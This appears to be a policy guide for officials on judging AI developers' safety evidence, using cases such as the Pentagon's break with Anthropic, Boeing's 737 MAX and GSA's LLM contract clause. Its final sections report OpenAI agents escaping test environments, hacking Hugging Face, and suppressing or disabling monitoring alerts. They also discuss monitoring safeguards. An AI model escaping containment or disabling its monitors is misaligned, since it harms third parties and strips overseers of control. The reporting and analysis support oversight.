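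On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Based on three earlier cases, Morse expects the court to grant it (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its contracts, but a permanent injunction blocks the wider restrictions. Mondaq advises contractors that they have no duty to remove Anthropic's products until a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing.

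The Pentagon's conduct shows how much it needed Claude. It cut Anthropic off but required the company to keep supplying Claude for up to six more months (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and it missed the resulting August deadline. Sources told the BBC that staff were still using Claude for intelligence work and operations against Iran a week before the department said it had stopped (MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*). Claude was deeply built into Maven, the Pentagon's main data platform. Shyam Sankar of Palantir, which runs Maven, said the replacement had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Palantir has a commercial reason to say so, and the delay suggests the change was harder than Sankar said.

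The Pentagon has contracts with Google, xAI and OpenAI. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts also rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. If so, its limits look much like the two Anthropic kept, but an official would need to see both companies' contracts to know whether they differ in wording or in who has the power to interpret it. Other parts of government may still want Anthropic's products. On 1 December, unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.2 to vetted cybersecurity teams in the US public sector.

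Neither court decided whether Claude's safeguards meet a safety standard, so officials elsewhere should treat the designation as almost no evidence either way about whether Anthropic is sound. Anthropic was willing to risk a $200m agreement, which is good evidence that it meant to keep the two restrictions but little evidence of how good its other safeguards are.

### Boeing's employees as the regulator's eyes

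The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft makers' employees carry out some certification work on its behalf. It relied on this system when it certified the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor.

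Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but that key certification engineers and the people deciding on pilot training said they didn't. An international panel of aviation authorities found in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess independently whether Boeing's certification work on it was adequate.

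In its final report, in September 2020, the House transportation committee described pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents perceived possible undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and considered the result catastrophic. Some of the employees acting for the FAA knew this but did not tell the agency.

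Parts of this record fit Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, such as the committee's finding that FAA managers had overruled their own experts at Boeing's urging. Deception explains other parts. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled the FAA group responsible for pilot training. They could also have fooled a regulator that had no sympathy for Boeing but no other source of information.

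The case also casts doubt on the idea that public responsibility guarantees scrutiny by public officials. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine auditing regimes and found public bodies heavily involved in aviation at every stage, from designing the audit to collecting and judging evidence. The FAA approved the 737 MAX, but much of its evidence came through Boeing employees. An official who relies on a developer's staff in this way should require them to report every change to a safeguard after the first review, and give them a protected way to reach the regulator without going through their managers.

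### Remedies and what they cost

A *legal right of access* removes the fear that an honest report will end the testing. The EU's AI Office already has this right, but AISI does not. If it raised reporting from 60% to 90% of failures, the value of a clean record would rise from 1.6 to 2.5. The developer may then answer only what the law requires, and American companies would face conflicting demands from two governments if the White House again asked them to wait. Britain could refuse to let a model on the market until AISI had tested it, but British hospitals and businesses would then get access later.

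An agency with several suppliers can more easily act on bad news about one of them, but it needs duplicate security approvals, more training and software that works with each product. Having more suppliers helps less if they share a weak point. The White House request covered both OpenAI and Anthropic, so an additional American supplier would not have protected AISI.

*Putting buying and regulation in separate offices* keeps a ministry's need for a product from influencing the decision on whether it is safe. The United States split its Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The drawback is that a separate regulator may never find faults that buyers see in daily use. Buyers should therefore have to report incidents to the regulator, but have no say over its findings.

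*Criteria fixed before results arrive* are the easiest remedy. An official who has set a written limit of a 1% failure rate will find it awkward to accept 3% from an indispensable supplier. Officials should also decide in advance what happens when a developer misses a criterion. Hegseth ordered in January that all the Pentagon's AI contracts permit any lawful use, so Anthropic knew the requirement before its February deadline. But the ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic, even unrelated to defence, went far beyond losing a contract. Fixed criteria can miss a new danger, so officials should be able to add a criterion if they give a written reason and apply it to every competing developer.

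*In-house testers* reduce the need for the developer's expertise. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical model tests, especially those that need access to a model's internals, and leave much of the other work to publicly supervised private auditors. They estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of employees, and suggest paying them with public money and industry fees. They call the estimate rough, and did not measure whether regimes with more public staff work better. Full independence would be expensive. The FAA's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that ending delegation would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Testers trained at public expense can also leave for a developer, and a long ban on such moves would deter good applicants.

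An agency that can adopt only one remedy this year should fix its criteria. After that, a testing institute should secure a right of access to models before it hires more staff, who can't test a model they don't receive.

### What people will only volunteer

The best argument against relying on compulsion is that officials can demand only what they know to ask for. The aviation industry learned this in December 1974, when an airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident. The crew reported it and United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached the airline whose plane crashed.

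The FAA set up a confidential reporting scheme the following year, and in 1976 handed it over to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. NASA removes names from the reports, and the FAA waives penalties for most inadvertent violations that people report within ten days. The scheme now receives about 100,000 reports a year, many of them about near misses that no inspector would have seen. Because people choose what to report, officials can use the reports to discover hazards but not to calculate how common they are.

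Voluntary disclosure can also protect the people who should be under scrutiny. In 2008 the Transportation Department's inspector general told Congress that Southwest Airlines had flown 46 aircraft on about 60,000 flights without required inspections for fuselage cracks. An FAA supervisor accepted the airline's disclosure and let it keep flying the uninspected planes. The inspector general blamed an overly collaborative relationship between the airline and the FAA office that supervised it.

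Whether voluntary or compulsory AI testing gives better evidence depends on how many failures the testers withhold. Suppose testers catch 70 of 100 unsound developers when developers cooperate, but only 50 when testing is compulsory, though they then report every failure. If ten of 100 sound developers fail either way, a sound developer is 1.8 times as likely as an unsound one to get a clean record from compulsory testing (90/50). A clean record from voluntary testing is stronger evidence only if testers report more than about 69% of the failures they find. At 60%, compulsory testing gives slightly stronger evidence, even though it catches fewer unsound developers.

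Governments can keep much of the benefit of both confidential reporting and independent testing by dividing the work as NASA and the FAA do. One office could take confidential reports from developers and their employees, with no power to penalise them for honest mistakes. The regulator would keep its right to test, and would not have to accept a voluntary report as proof that a developer had fixed a reported fault.

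## Scoring safety evidence in a government purchase

A government buyer can refuse to pay until it gets the safety evidence it wants, but it loses most of that power once it signs a contract, so it has to decide what counts as safe enough, and how a bidder can show it, before it invites bids.

Suppose a US federal benefits agency wants an AI assistant to draft letters to claimants, which caseworkers will check before sending.

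### Define the use and set the minimum

The agency first writes down what the assistant will do, which records and tools it can reach, and what could happen if it makes an error. A wrong figure in a draft wastes a few minutes if a caseworker catches it, but the same error could stop a family's income if the assistant's answer settles the claim and nobody checks it.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets policy for federal agencies, bases its rules on this difference. Under its April 2025 memorandum M-25-21, a use of AI is high-impact if the output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Agencies must test such a system and assess its impact before they use it, then monitor it, keep people in charge of it and offer a way to appeal.

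A companion memorandum on buying, M-25-22, requires agencies to work out early whether a purchase may involve a high-impact use, to test products where practicable, and to write contract terms on data, monitoring and changing suppliers. It exempts common commercial products that contain some AI. One factor in that exemption is whether the product has substantial purposes other than AI, according to Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors*. A third memorandum, M-26-04, of December 2025, covers truthfulness and political neutrality, and has agencies collect documents such as system cards and acceptable use policies.

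None of the three sets a numerical limit on failures, so the agency has to choose its own. For the letters it might require:

- 95% confidence that no more than 0.5% of drafts misstate what a claimant is owed
- no disclosure of one claimant's records to another in 600 attempts by specialists
- a list of every safety test and audit of the offered version, including failed and abandoned ones
- a list of the lawful requests that the assistant will refuse.

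### Why safety should first be a pass mark

Agencies often score bids with a weighted average:

total = safety weight × safety score + (1 − safety weight) × score for everything else

Suppose bidder A scores 4 out of 10 for safety and 9 for everything else, while bidder B scores 8 for safety and 7 for everything else. With safety weighted at 20%, A wins by 8.0 to 7.2, even if the agency considers anything below 6 unsafe. A bidder that scored zero for safety and 10 for everything else would also total 8.0 and beat B.

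Giving safety more weight doesn't solve this. B overtakes A once safety counts for more than a third of the total, but if A raised its other score to 10, safety would have to count for more than 43%. A weighted average lets a high score in one area make up for a low score in another. That is reasonable for price and speed, but not for safety, because a low price doesn't help a claimant whose medical records are disclosed to a stranger.

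If the agency sets a pass mark of 6, A drops out before anyone scores its price or features. But the test may be too imprecise to distinguish a product at 5.9 from one at 6.1, and only the second would pass. Letting a bidder that narrowly fails try again would weaken the test, because an unsound developer in the running example has a 51% chance of passing at least once in two tries. The agency can instead run more trials on every product near the pass mark and judge all the results together.

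Safety above the minimum should earn points when it prevents harm to the agency. Suppose the agency sends a million letters a year and each error that reaches a claimant costs $400 to put right. If one product gets 0.4% of letters wrong and another gets 0.1% wrong, the second saves $1.2m a year, and the agency could fairly pay up to that much more a year for it. Cutting the error rate from 0.02% to 0.01% would save only $40,000 a year and should earn very few points.

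Some safety improvements have no value for a particular purchase. If the assistant can't send money, the agency gains nothing from a product that is harder to trick into making payments. A longer system card shouldn't earn points either, unless it contains evidence about the risks the agency has listed.

### Invite bids and test the products

Federal law generally requires agencies to award competitive contracts solely on the factors named in the solicitation, the document that invites bids. The solicitation therefore has to include the pass mark, the tests and the rule for extra points.

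In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for the whole federal government, added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to its main schedule of approved products, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use*. The benefits agency could therefore ask all three suppliers for bids and run the same tests on each product under the same conditions.

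A government buyer should keep its test questions secret from bidders and save some for later, so that developers can't train their models on them. The staff who score safety should finish before they see the prices, since a cheap bid can make a borderline result look acceptable.

When a bidder fails, the agency should record that it did not meet the requirement for this purchase. Finding the company unfit to hold contracts is a separate and more serious step. GSA's rules, reproduced in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026), require officials to give a company written reasons for such a finding. Officials must also avoid repeating the finding based on the same past performance information, because repeated findings could amount to an unofficial ban.

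### What GSA's clause gives the buyer

On 28 September 2026, GSA issued a standard clause for buying large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind Claude and ChatGPT. The clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, took effect on 19 October as a class deviation, which lets GSA change its purchasing rules before formal rulemaking. According to MeriTalk, it applies to new GSA solicitations, and contracting officers may add it to earlier ones or to existing contracts. Under the rules Koses sets out, a supplier must get something in return ("appropriate consideration") when its existing contract is changed.

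According to Mondaq, the clause applies only if the government is buying a system in which the LLM is a "material feature" and if government data goes directly into the LLM or comes out of it. The letter-drafting assistant meets both conditions, but a contractor's own use of a chatbot for back-office work generally doesn't.

An agency covered by the clause can run automated tests of the LLM for safety, truthfulness, bias and other factors it chooses. It can also suspend use "at any time", according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, welcomed the firmer suspension power because these tools can behave unexpectedly. The clause also covers tests for "unsolicited ideological content", a term that worries Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation. In FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’*,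 she said people could interpret it very differently. A buyer can reduce that risk by publishing its criteria and applying them to every supplier.

FedScoop and Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) report these deadlines for telling the government about problems and changes:

| Event | Deadline for notice |
|---|---|
| The contractor plans a material change, such as adding or replacing an LLM | 30 days before |
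| The company that provides the model announces its withdrawal | Five business days after that announcement |
| A change materially weakens safeguards, increases bias or worsens performance | Within seven days |
| The contractor learns of a material violation of the clause | Within 72 hours |
| A security incident may affect government data | Within 72 hours of discovery, then daily updates |

In GSA's March draft, the seven-day notice period began only when the contractor identified the change, so caseworkers could have used the weaker version of the assistant for much longer than a week before the agency found out. An agency that can't accept that delay should require its approval before a new version goes live.

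Subcontractors that handle government data must meet the relevant parts of the clause. The main contractor must use "best efforts" to vet them, and Legal 500 says the contractor may rely on their attestations and on existing audits or certificates. The contractor remains responsible even if it doesn't control the model, so a reseller may promise things that only the developer can deliver. The agency should also ask for the developer's written commitment.

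The clause also requires a means of human oversight and, for systems that work in several steps, a summary of the recorded steps. MeriTalk notes that this doesn't include an explanation of the model's internal reasoning. Caseworkers may therefore see which records the assistant consulted without learning why it chose a figure.

GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), does not require an outside safety audit, and the accounts of the final clause by FedScoop, MeriTalk, Mondaq and Legal 500 don't mention one. They don't mention a minimum safety score either, and the government has a right to test but no stated duty to do so. A supplier could therefore comply with everything these accounts describe and still sell a model that the benefits agency would consider unsafe. The agency has to set its own minimum score, and require an audit if the use is risky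 enough to justify one.

### How the clause changed between March and September

GSA's first draft of the AI clause followed the government's break with Anthropic, according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*. The draft would have given the government a licence to use the AI for "any lawful Government purpose". It would also have barred the system from refusing requests on the basis of the supplier's "discretionary policies", though GSA added that suppliers would not have to retrain the model or alter its weights.

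The case for the override is that elected governments and courts decide what agencies may lawfully do, and an agency can't plan its work around a product that may refuse some tasks. One rule for all suppliers would also save each agency from negotiating over every company's terms of use.

The argument against the draft is that a supplier's restrictions can be part of its safeguards. Developers train many refusals into the model itself, which the draft did not require suppliers to change, so complying would mostly have meant loosening the filters and instructions around the model. The government might then have used a configuration that the developer's system card and audits didn't cover. Suppliers also have a legitimate interest in refusing work for which they consider their product unreliable.

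GSA dropped the broad licence in June, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). PSC (2026), a contractors' association, welcomed the narrower licence but called some duties on developers of open-weight models unworkable. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) explains that the June draft also extended duties to companies that might not be party to the main contract. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to parts of the draft, and *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) lists the possible exclusion of open-source AI among the main complaints.

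| Subject | March draft | June draft | Clause in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Any lawful government purpose | A narrower licence | A licence to use the LLM |
| Foreign technology | Banned, including components | No outright ban on components | Contractors must maximise use of US systems and disclose changes made for foreign governments |
| Supply chain | Main contractor answers for every provider | Separate duties for four kinds of company | Duties pass to subcontractors that handle government data |
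| Neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to follow "unbiased AI principles" | Detailed mandatory duties | "Reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy and objectivity |
| Suspension | Until the supplier resolves performance problems | The same | At any time |

The final clause still overrides a supplier's commercial terms where the two conflict, according to Mondaq, so a usage restriction that appears only in those terms may be weaker than the supplier assumes. To avoid a dispute mid-contract, the agency can check the list of refusals in the bid against the work it needs done, and both sides can record in the contract each remaining restriction and who interprets it.

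### How a contract turns an assurance into an obligation

A *warranty* is a contractual statement that something is true, with consequences if it isn't. It is more useful when it concerns facts the supplier knows. The buyer and supplier have much less to argue about when the supplier warrants that it disclosed every failed test than when it warrants that the product is "safe", because they can disagree about what "safe" means.

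| Assurance in the bid | Term to put in the contract | If the supplier breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| An outside party has audited the product | The audit covers the delivered version and settings; the agency may read the full report and question the auditor | The agency rejects the product or ends the order |
| The developer tests every new version | No new version goes live until it passes the agency's tests; the old one stays available meanwhile | The agency withholds payment until the supplier restores the old version |
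| Safeguards block disclosure of records | A maximum failure rate, the test that measures it and a right to repeat that test | The supplier fixes the fault by a set date or loses the contract |
| The company reports incidents | A deadline, preserved logs and access for an investigator | The agency suspends use and recovers its costs |

Penalties still have to outweigh the profit from a false assurance. FedScoop reports that GSA capped a contractor's liability for decommissioning costs after a termination for cause at 25% of the affected order. Suppose an unsound supplier stands to make $6m from a $20m order and has a 40% chance of being exposed halfway through. If exposed, it keeps $3m of profit and pays up to $5m, so it loses at most $2m. On average, the false assurance earns it at least $2.8m.

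The False Claims Act can reverse that result. It lets the government recover three times its losses from a contractor that knowingly makes a false claim, plus a penalty for each claim. If the product was worthless and the agency had paid $10m before the false claim was exposed, the supplier could owe $30m. Even if the government could prove that the supplier acted knowingly in only half of the exposed cases, the supplier would lose $3.2m on average.

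Proving knowledge requires dated statements and the raw test results behind them, so the agency should collect both before the award. The falsehood must also matter to the decision to pay. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court said that if the government pays a claim in full while knowing that a requirement was violated, that is very strong evidence that the requirement was not material. An agency that keeps paying after a failed safety test can therefore weaken its own case.

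In 2025 the European Commission published updated model contract clauses for public buyers of AI, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. The full version requires the supplier to maintain a risk management system, provide technical documentation and logs, and cooperate with audits by the buyer or its representative. The model clauses are voluntary and leave payment and liability to the rest of the contract. GSA's clause is compulsory where it applies and sets exact notice deadlines, so an American agency could usefully add the European audit right to it.

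### Monitoring, exit and common failures

Agencies can still misapply good evidence by accepting a certificate for a different system from the one they are buying. In 2025 AI companies were offering their models through platforms such as Microsoft Azure and Amazon Web Services while they waited for their own accreditation under FedRAMP, the federal security approval programme for cloud services. Approval of a hosting platform helps show how well it protects data, but not whether a model gives claimants correct figures. The contracting officer should check that the product name, version and settings on every certificate match those in the bid.

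Another common failure is testing only once. Suppose a supplier's audit and the agency's own test have raised the estimate that its safeguards are sound to 90%. If each update has a 10% chance of breaking sound safeguards, and nobody repairs them, the estimate falls to 59% after four updates. If the product then passes a new test that 90% of sound products and 30% of unsound ones pass, the estimate rises to 81%. The agency should repeat its tests after every material change, and at fixed intervals in case it misses a change. Caseworkers' corrections are also evidence, because a sudden rise in wrong figures may reveal an update before the supplier's notice arrives.

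The agency also needs a way to switch suppliers. Suppose a new fault would cost it $2m a year, but moving to another product would cost $3m. With a year left on the contract, the agency saves money by tolerating the fault, and the supplier knows this. If preparation had cut the cost of moving to $1m, the agency could credibly threaten to leave. Being able to switch also matters when prices change. In late October MeriTalk (2026) reported new terms for GSA's Claude deal, which replace introductory per-user pricing with charges based on consumption. The new terms include a 40% discount on usage, but an agency with no alternative has little choice but to accept them.

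GSA's clause helps by requiring contractors to let agencies export their data in open or standard formats and to avoid restrictions that materially impair migration. But an exported file doesn't include caseworkers' experience or guarantee that instructions written for one model will work with another. The benefits agency should run a sample of its letters through a second product each year and record what breaks. At the end of the contract, the supplier must delete government data and custom versions of the model unless the contracting officer directs otherwise. The agency should first load the exported records into the new system and check that they work, because it can't ask for another copy after the deletion.

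## Deciding whether to clear, restrict or penalise, and revising the decision

A buyer that doubts one product can usually choose another, but a regulator deciding whether to allow a model on the market has to weigh the harm an unsafe model could do against what people would lose if the regulator blocked a safe one.

### How sure an official needs to be

Let *p* be the probability that the developer is sound, *H* the harm from clearing an unsound developer's model, and *C* the cost of holding back a sound one's. The official should clear the model only if the expected harm of clearing it is below the expected cost of holding it back:

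(1 − *p*) × *H* < *p* × *C*

The odds of soundness must therefore exceed *H*/*C*. If wrongly clearing a model is 20 times as bad as wrongly holding it back, the odds must exceed 20 to 1, so the official needs a probability above about 95%. For an assistant that drafts letters for caseworkers to check, the ratio might be 3, and the official would need only 75%. For a model whose weights the developer will publish, the ratio might be 100, and the official would need 99%.

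In the running example, the official starts from a 50% chance that the developer is sound. The developer passes an audit with a likelihood ratio of 3. It then passes an independent attack test that 80 of 100 sound developers and 20 of 100 unsound ones would pass, a ratio of 4. The odds that it is sound rise to 12 to 1, or 92%, short of the 20 to 1 needed when the cost ratio is 20. One in 13 developers with this record would be unsound, so if *H* is $1bn and *C* is $50m, clearing the model has an expected harm of $77m, while holding it back has an expected cost of $46m. A third independent piece of evidence with a ratio of 1.7 would justify clearance.

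### Counting the same evidence twice

The 92% figure depends on the two checks being independent. Of 100 sound and 100 unsound developers, 90 sound ones and 30 unsound ones pass the first check. If the second team collects its own data, it passes 72 of those 90 sound developers and six of the 30 unsound ones, so 92% of the developers that pass both checks are sound.

Suppose instead that the second check is an audit of the developer's own test data, the same data that led the first assessor to pass those 30 unsound developers. If the auditor also passes 18 of the 30, then 72 sound and 18 unsound developers pass both checks, and the probability that a developer who passes both is sound is only 80%. The second check has a ratio of 1.3 instead of 4, though its report may read exactly the same.

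METR's conclusion that GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement rested partly on OpenAI's own scores. An official who gives full weight to both counts the scores twice. To avoid this, the official should find out who collected the data behind each document, then ask what each new assessor could have found that the earlier ones could not.

### The objection that the numbers are guesses

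Nobody knows the true ratios, and an official could adjust them to get the desired answer. Using ranges instead of single figures makes this harder and often shows that the exact figures don't matter. Suppose the official thinks the first ratio is between 2 and 4 and the second is between 3 and 5. The combined ratio is then between 6 and 20, and the probability of soundness is between 86% and 95%.

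If a wrong clearance is 20 times as bad as a wrong refusal, even the top of that range only reaches the break-even point, so the official should not clear the model. If it is five times as bad, the threshold for clearance is 83%, and even the bottom of the range is high enough. Officials who disagree about this case should therefore focus on how much worse a wrong clearance would be, rather than on the exact quality of the audit. The starting estimate can matter as much. If it is 20%, the same evidence gives a range of 60% to 83%, which no longer justifies clearance when a wrong clearance is five times as bad.

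Officials may also object to putting a price on deaths. They can set the cost ratio without doing so by asking how many sound models they would hold back to stop one unsound model. They should answer this question before they see the evidence on a particular developer.

A written record lets a colleague or a court find the number they dispute. It should give:

- the starting estimate and the reason for it
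- a range for each piece of evidence, and any data it shares with another piece
- the cost ratio, and who set it
- the finding that would reverse the decision.

An agency that keeps these records can later check how often developers it rated 90% likely to be sound turned out to be sound, though the records don't make the guesses accurate.

### Who should bear the burden of proof

When a developer seeks clearance, it should generally have to supply the proof, because it holds most of the evidence and can most easily produce more. Until it does, the official should not clear the model. No developer can prove that a model will never do harm, so the official has to say in advance what is enough, such as 600 trials without a failure. An official who requires 95% certainty shouldn't also resolve every doubtful ratio against the developer. The 95% threshold already allows for the greater harm of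 a wrong clearance, so doing both would apply the same caution twice.

Florida's attorney general wants the burden to apply much earlier. He has asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party, according to the National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*. The argument is that experimental models can hurt outsiders before anyone seeks permission to release them. But until somebody decided who approves the guardrails and by what standard, even a sound developer would have to stop its research.

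The government should have to prove its case when it wants to penalise a developer, because it can compel documents and because a fine punishes past conduct instead of preventing future harm. American civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. Under the decision rule, that standard treats wrongly accepting a claim and wrongly rejecting it as equally bad. If wrongly clearing a model is 20 times as bad as wrongly holding it back, a 20% chance that the developer is unsound is more than enough to hold back the model, but far too low to justify a fine under the courts' standard.

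### Choices between yes and no

An official at 92% can allow release with conditions, as well as full release or none. The table uses the same $1bn and $50m, with invented effects for each condition.

| Choice | Assumed effect | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Clear without conditions | None | $77m |
| Hold back | People lose the full $50m if the model is sound | $46m |
| Clear with added monitoring | Halves the harm from an unsound model; costs $5m | $43m |
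| Release to vetted customers only | Cuts that harm to a quarter; loses $20m if the model is sound | $38m |
| Commission another independent audit, then clear on a pass | 90% of sound developers and 30% of unsound ones pass | $28m, plus the fee and the cost of delay |

The further audit is the best choice if its fee and the delay together cost less than about $10m. The official could also let vetted customers use the model during the audit, though this works badly for a model with published weights.

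A *time limit* helps because stopping a model costs more once people depend on it. Suppose withdrawing a sound model would cost $100m, while refusing to release it would have cost $50m. The official would need to be 95% sure that the model is sound to approve it, but only 91% sure to keep it in use, so a model judged 92% likely to be sound would stay in use even though it would not have been approved at that probability. If the approval expires after six months unless the official renews it, users can prepare for the model's withdrawal and the developer has a reason to supply new evidence.

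Conditions also need a check from outside the company. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accepted OpenAI's corporate restructuring in October 2025 after negotiating concessions. He said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the concessions would ensure that "safety will be prioritized". The agreement required an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to a Politico report relayed in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). In May 2026 a coalition of more than 50 organisations asked him to revisit the deal, citing new evidence from a trial between Elon Musk and Altman, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). Two months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The committee may have prevented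 other failures, but an official can judge that only by seeing what it reviewed and decided. A condition like this should therefore also require the developer to hand over those records.

### What the Hugging Face breach revealed

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could find and exploit software flaws. The agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, where they were active for about two and a half days. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The known damage was therefore limited, but the breach tested several of OpenAI's assurances about its own research.

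The first column below gives California's summary of those assurances, from the state Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

| Earlier assurance, in California's summary | What came out later | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ran experimental tests under strict control and with constant oversight | It did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important | OpenAI's admission, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) |
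| Its test environments were strong enough to contain the models | Agents got out, reached the internet and entered another company's systems | OpenAI's and Hugging Face's accounts |
| It monitored its models robustly | It learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later | OpenAI's account, as California reports it |
| The same | It had ignored or missed signs of earlier escapes | California's allegation |

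Before relying on this comparison, an official should check which models and tests OpenAI's original statements covered. OpenAI said the attack mainly involved an internal research model with reduced safeguards. The breach is therefore strong evidence about OpenAI's control of its experiments but much weaker evidence about the filters in its public products. A buyer of the letter-drafting assistant should lower its estimate less than a regulator deciding whether OpenAI can safely test a more dangerous model.

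To revise an estimate after a breach, an official should ask how often a sound developer would have one too. Suppose 2% of sound developers and 20% of unsound ones would have such a breach in a year. The breach is then ten times as likely at an unsound developer, so a developer previously given a 92% probability of being sound drops to 55%. Suppose also that the breach showed a description of monitoring to be false, and that this description had earlier been counted as favouring soundness by 3 to 1. The official should remove that evidence too, which lowers the probability to 29%.

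OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the problem had been "identified by every major AI lab". Anthropic and Meta have reported that their systems broke into places they shouldn't have, so officials have less reason to rank OpenAI below them on this point. But his statement doesn't show that OpenAI's own assurances were accurate. If every developer has such breaches, a regulator with a fixed minimum standard may have to conclude that none of them meets it.

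After the breach, OpenAI promised tighter controls on agents, more isolated test environments and more money for stopping misbehaviour quickly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). These commitments are new, so they deserve little weight until tested. An early test came on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security. California alleges that an agent escaped during a training run, and that OpenAI detected this within minutes but let the run continue for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. If so, OpenAI detected the escape much faster than in July, but nothing stopped the run automatically.

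In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). An official who makes monitoring a condition of clearance should therefore require that an alert automatically stop the model and that the model have no access to the monitoring system.

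### How officials have responded

Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and sued two OpenAI entities on 16 November. California alleges that they created a public nuisance and competed unfairly, partly by making misleading statements about safety. The state says OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported only 27 such incidents when the suit was filed. The larger number is OpenAI's own count of incidents, not of successful attacks. California also alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications.

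Pusateri told the Associated Press that since the breach OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. (METR and Redwood edited their independent report after OpenAI commented on it.) His response answers the charge that OpenAI neglects safety better than it answers the charge that the company's earlier statements misled people.

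The state wants a court to order changes, make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and fine each defendant $2,500 per violation. The total fine would depend heavily on what the court counts as a violation. The two named defendants would owe $400,000 between them if it treated 80 incidents as one violation each, and $5bn if it counted a misleading statement once for each of a million customers. No court has ruled on the claims, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The latest development reported in Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* is that Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter on 22 November.

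The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed on 30 September that it had been investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies since the summer. It did not say then whether it had found any violations (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic legal demands for documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

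European Commission officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about the companies' incidents before the incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In late August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information under the AI Act, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set of requests covered security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release. Another asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data.

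The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, discussed the safety requests publicly in October. *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office sent the requests because it judged the two companies' voluntary documents insufficient. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents. One likely difficulty is that OpenAI's attack came from a research model it had not put on the market. If the replies are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself. None of these accounts reports a finding or a fine against either company.

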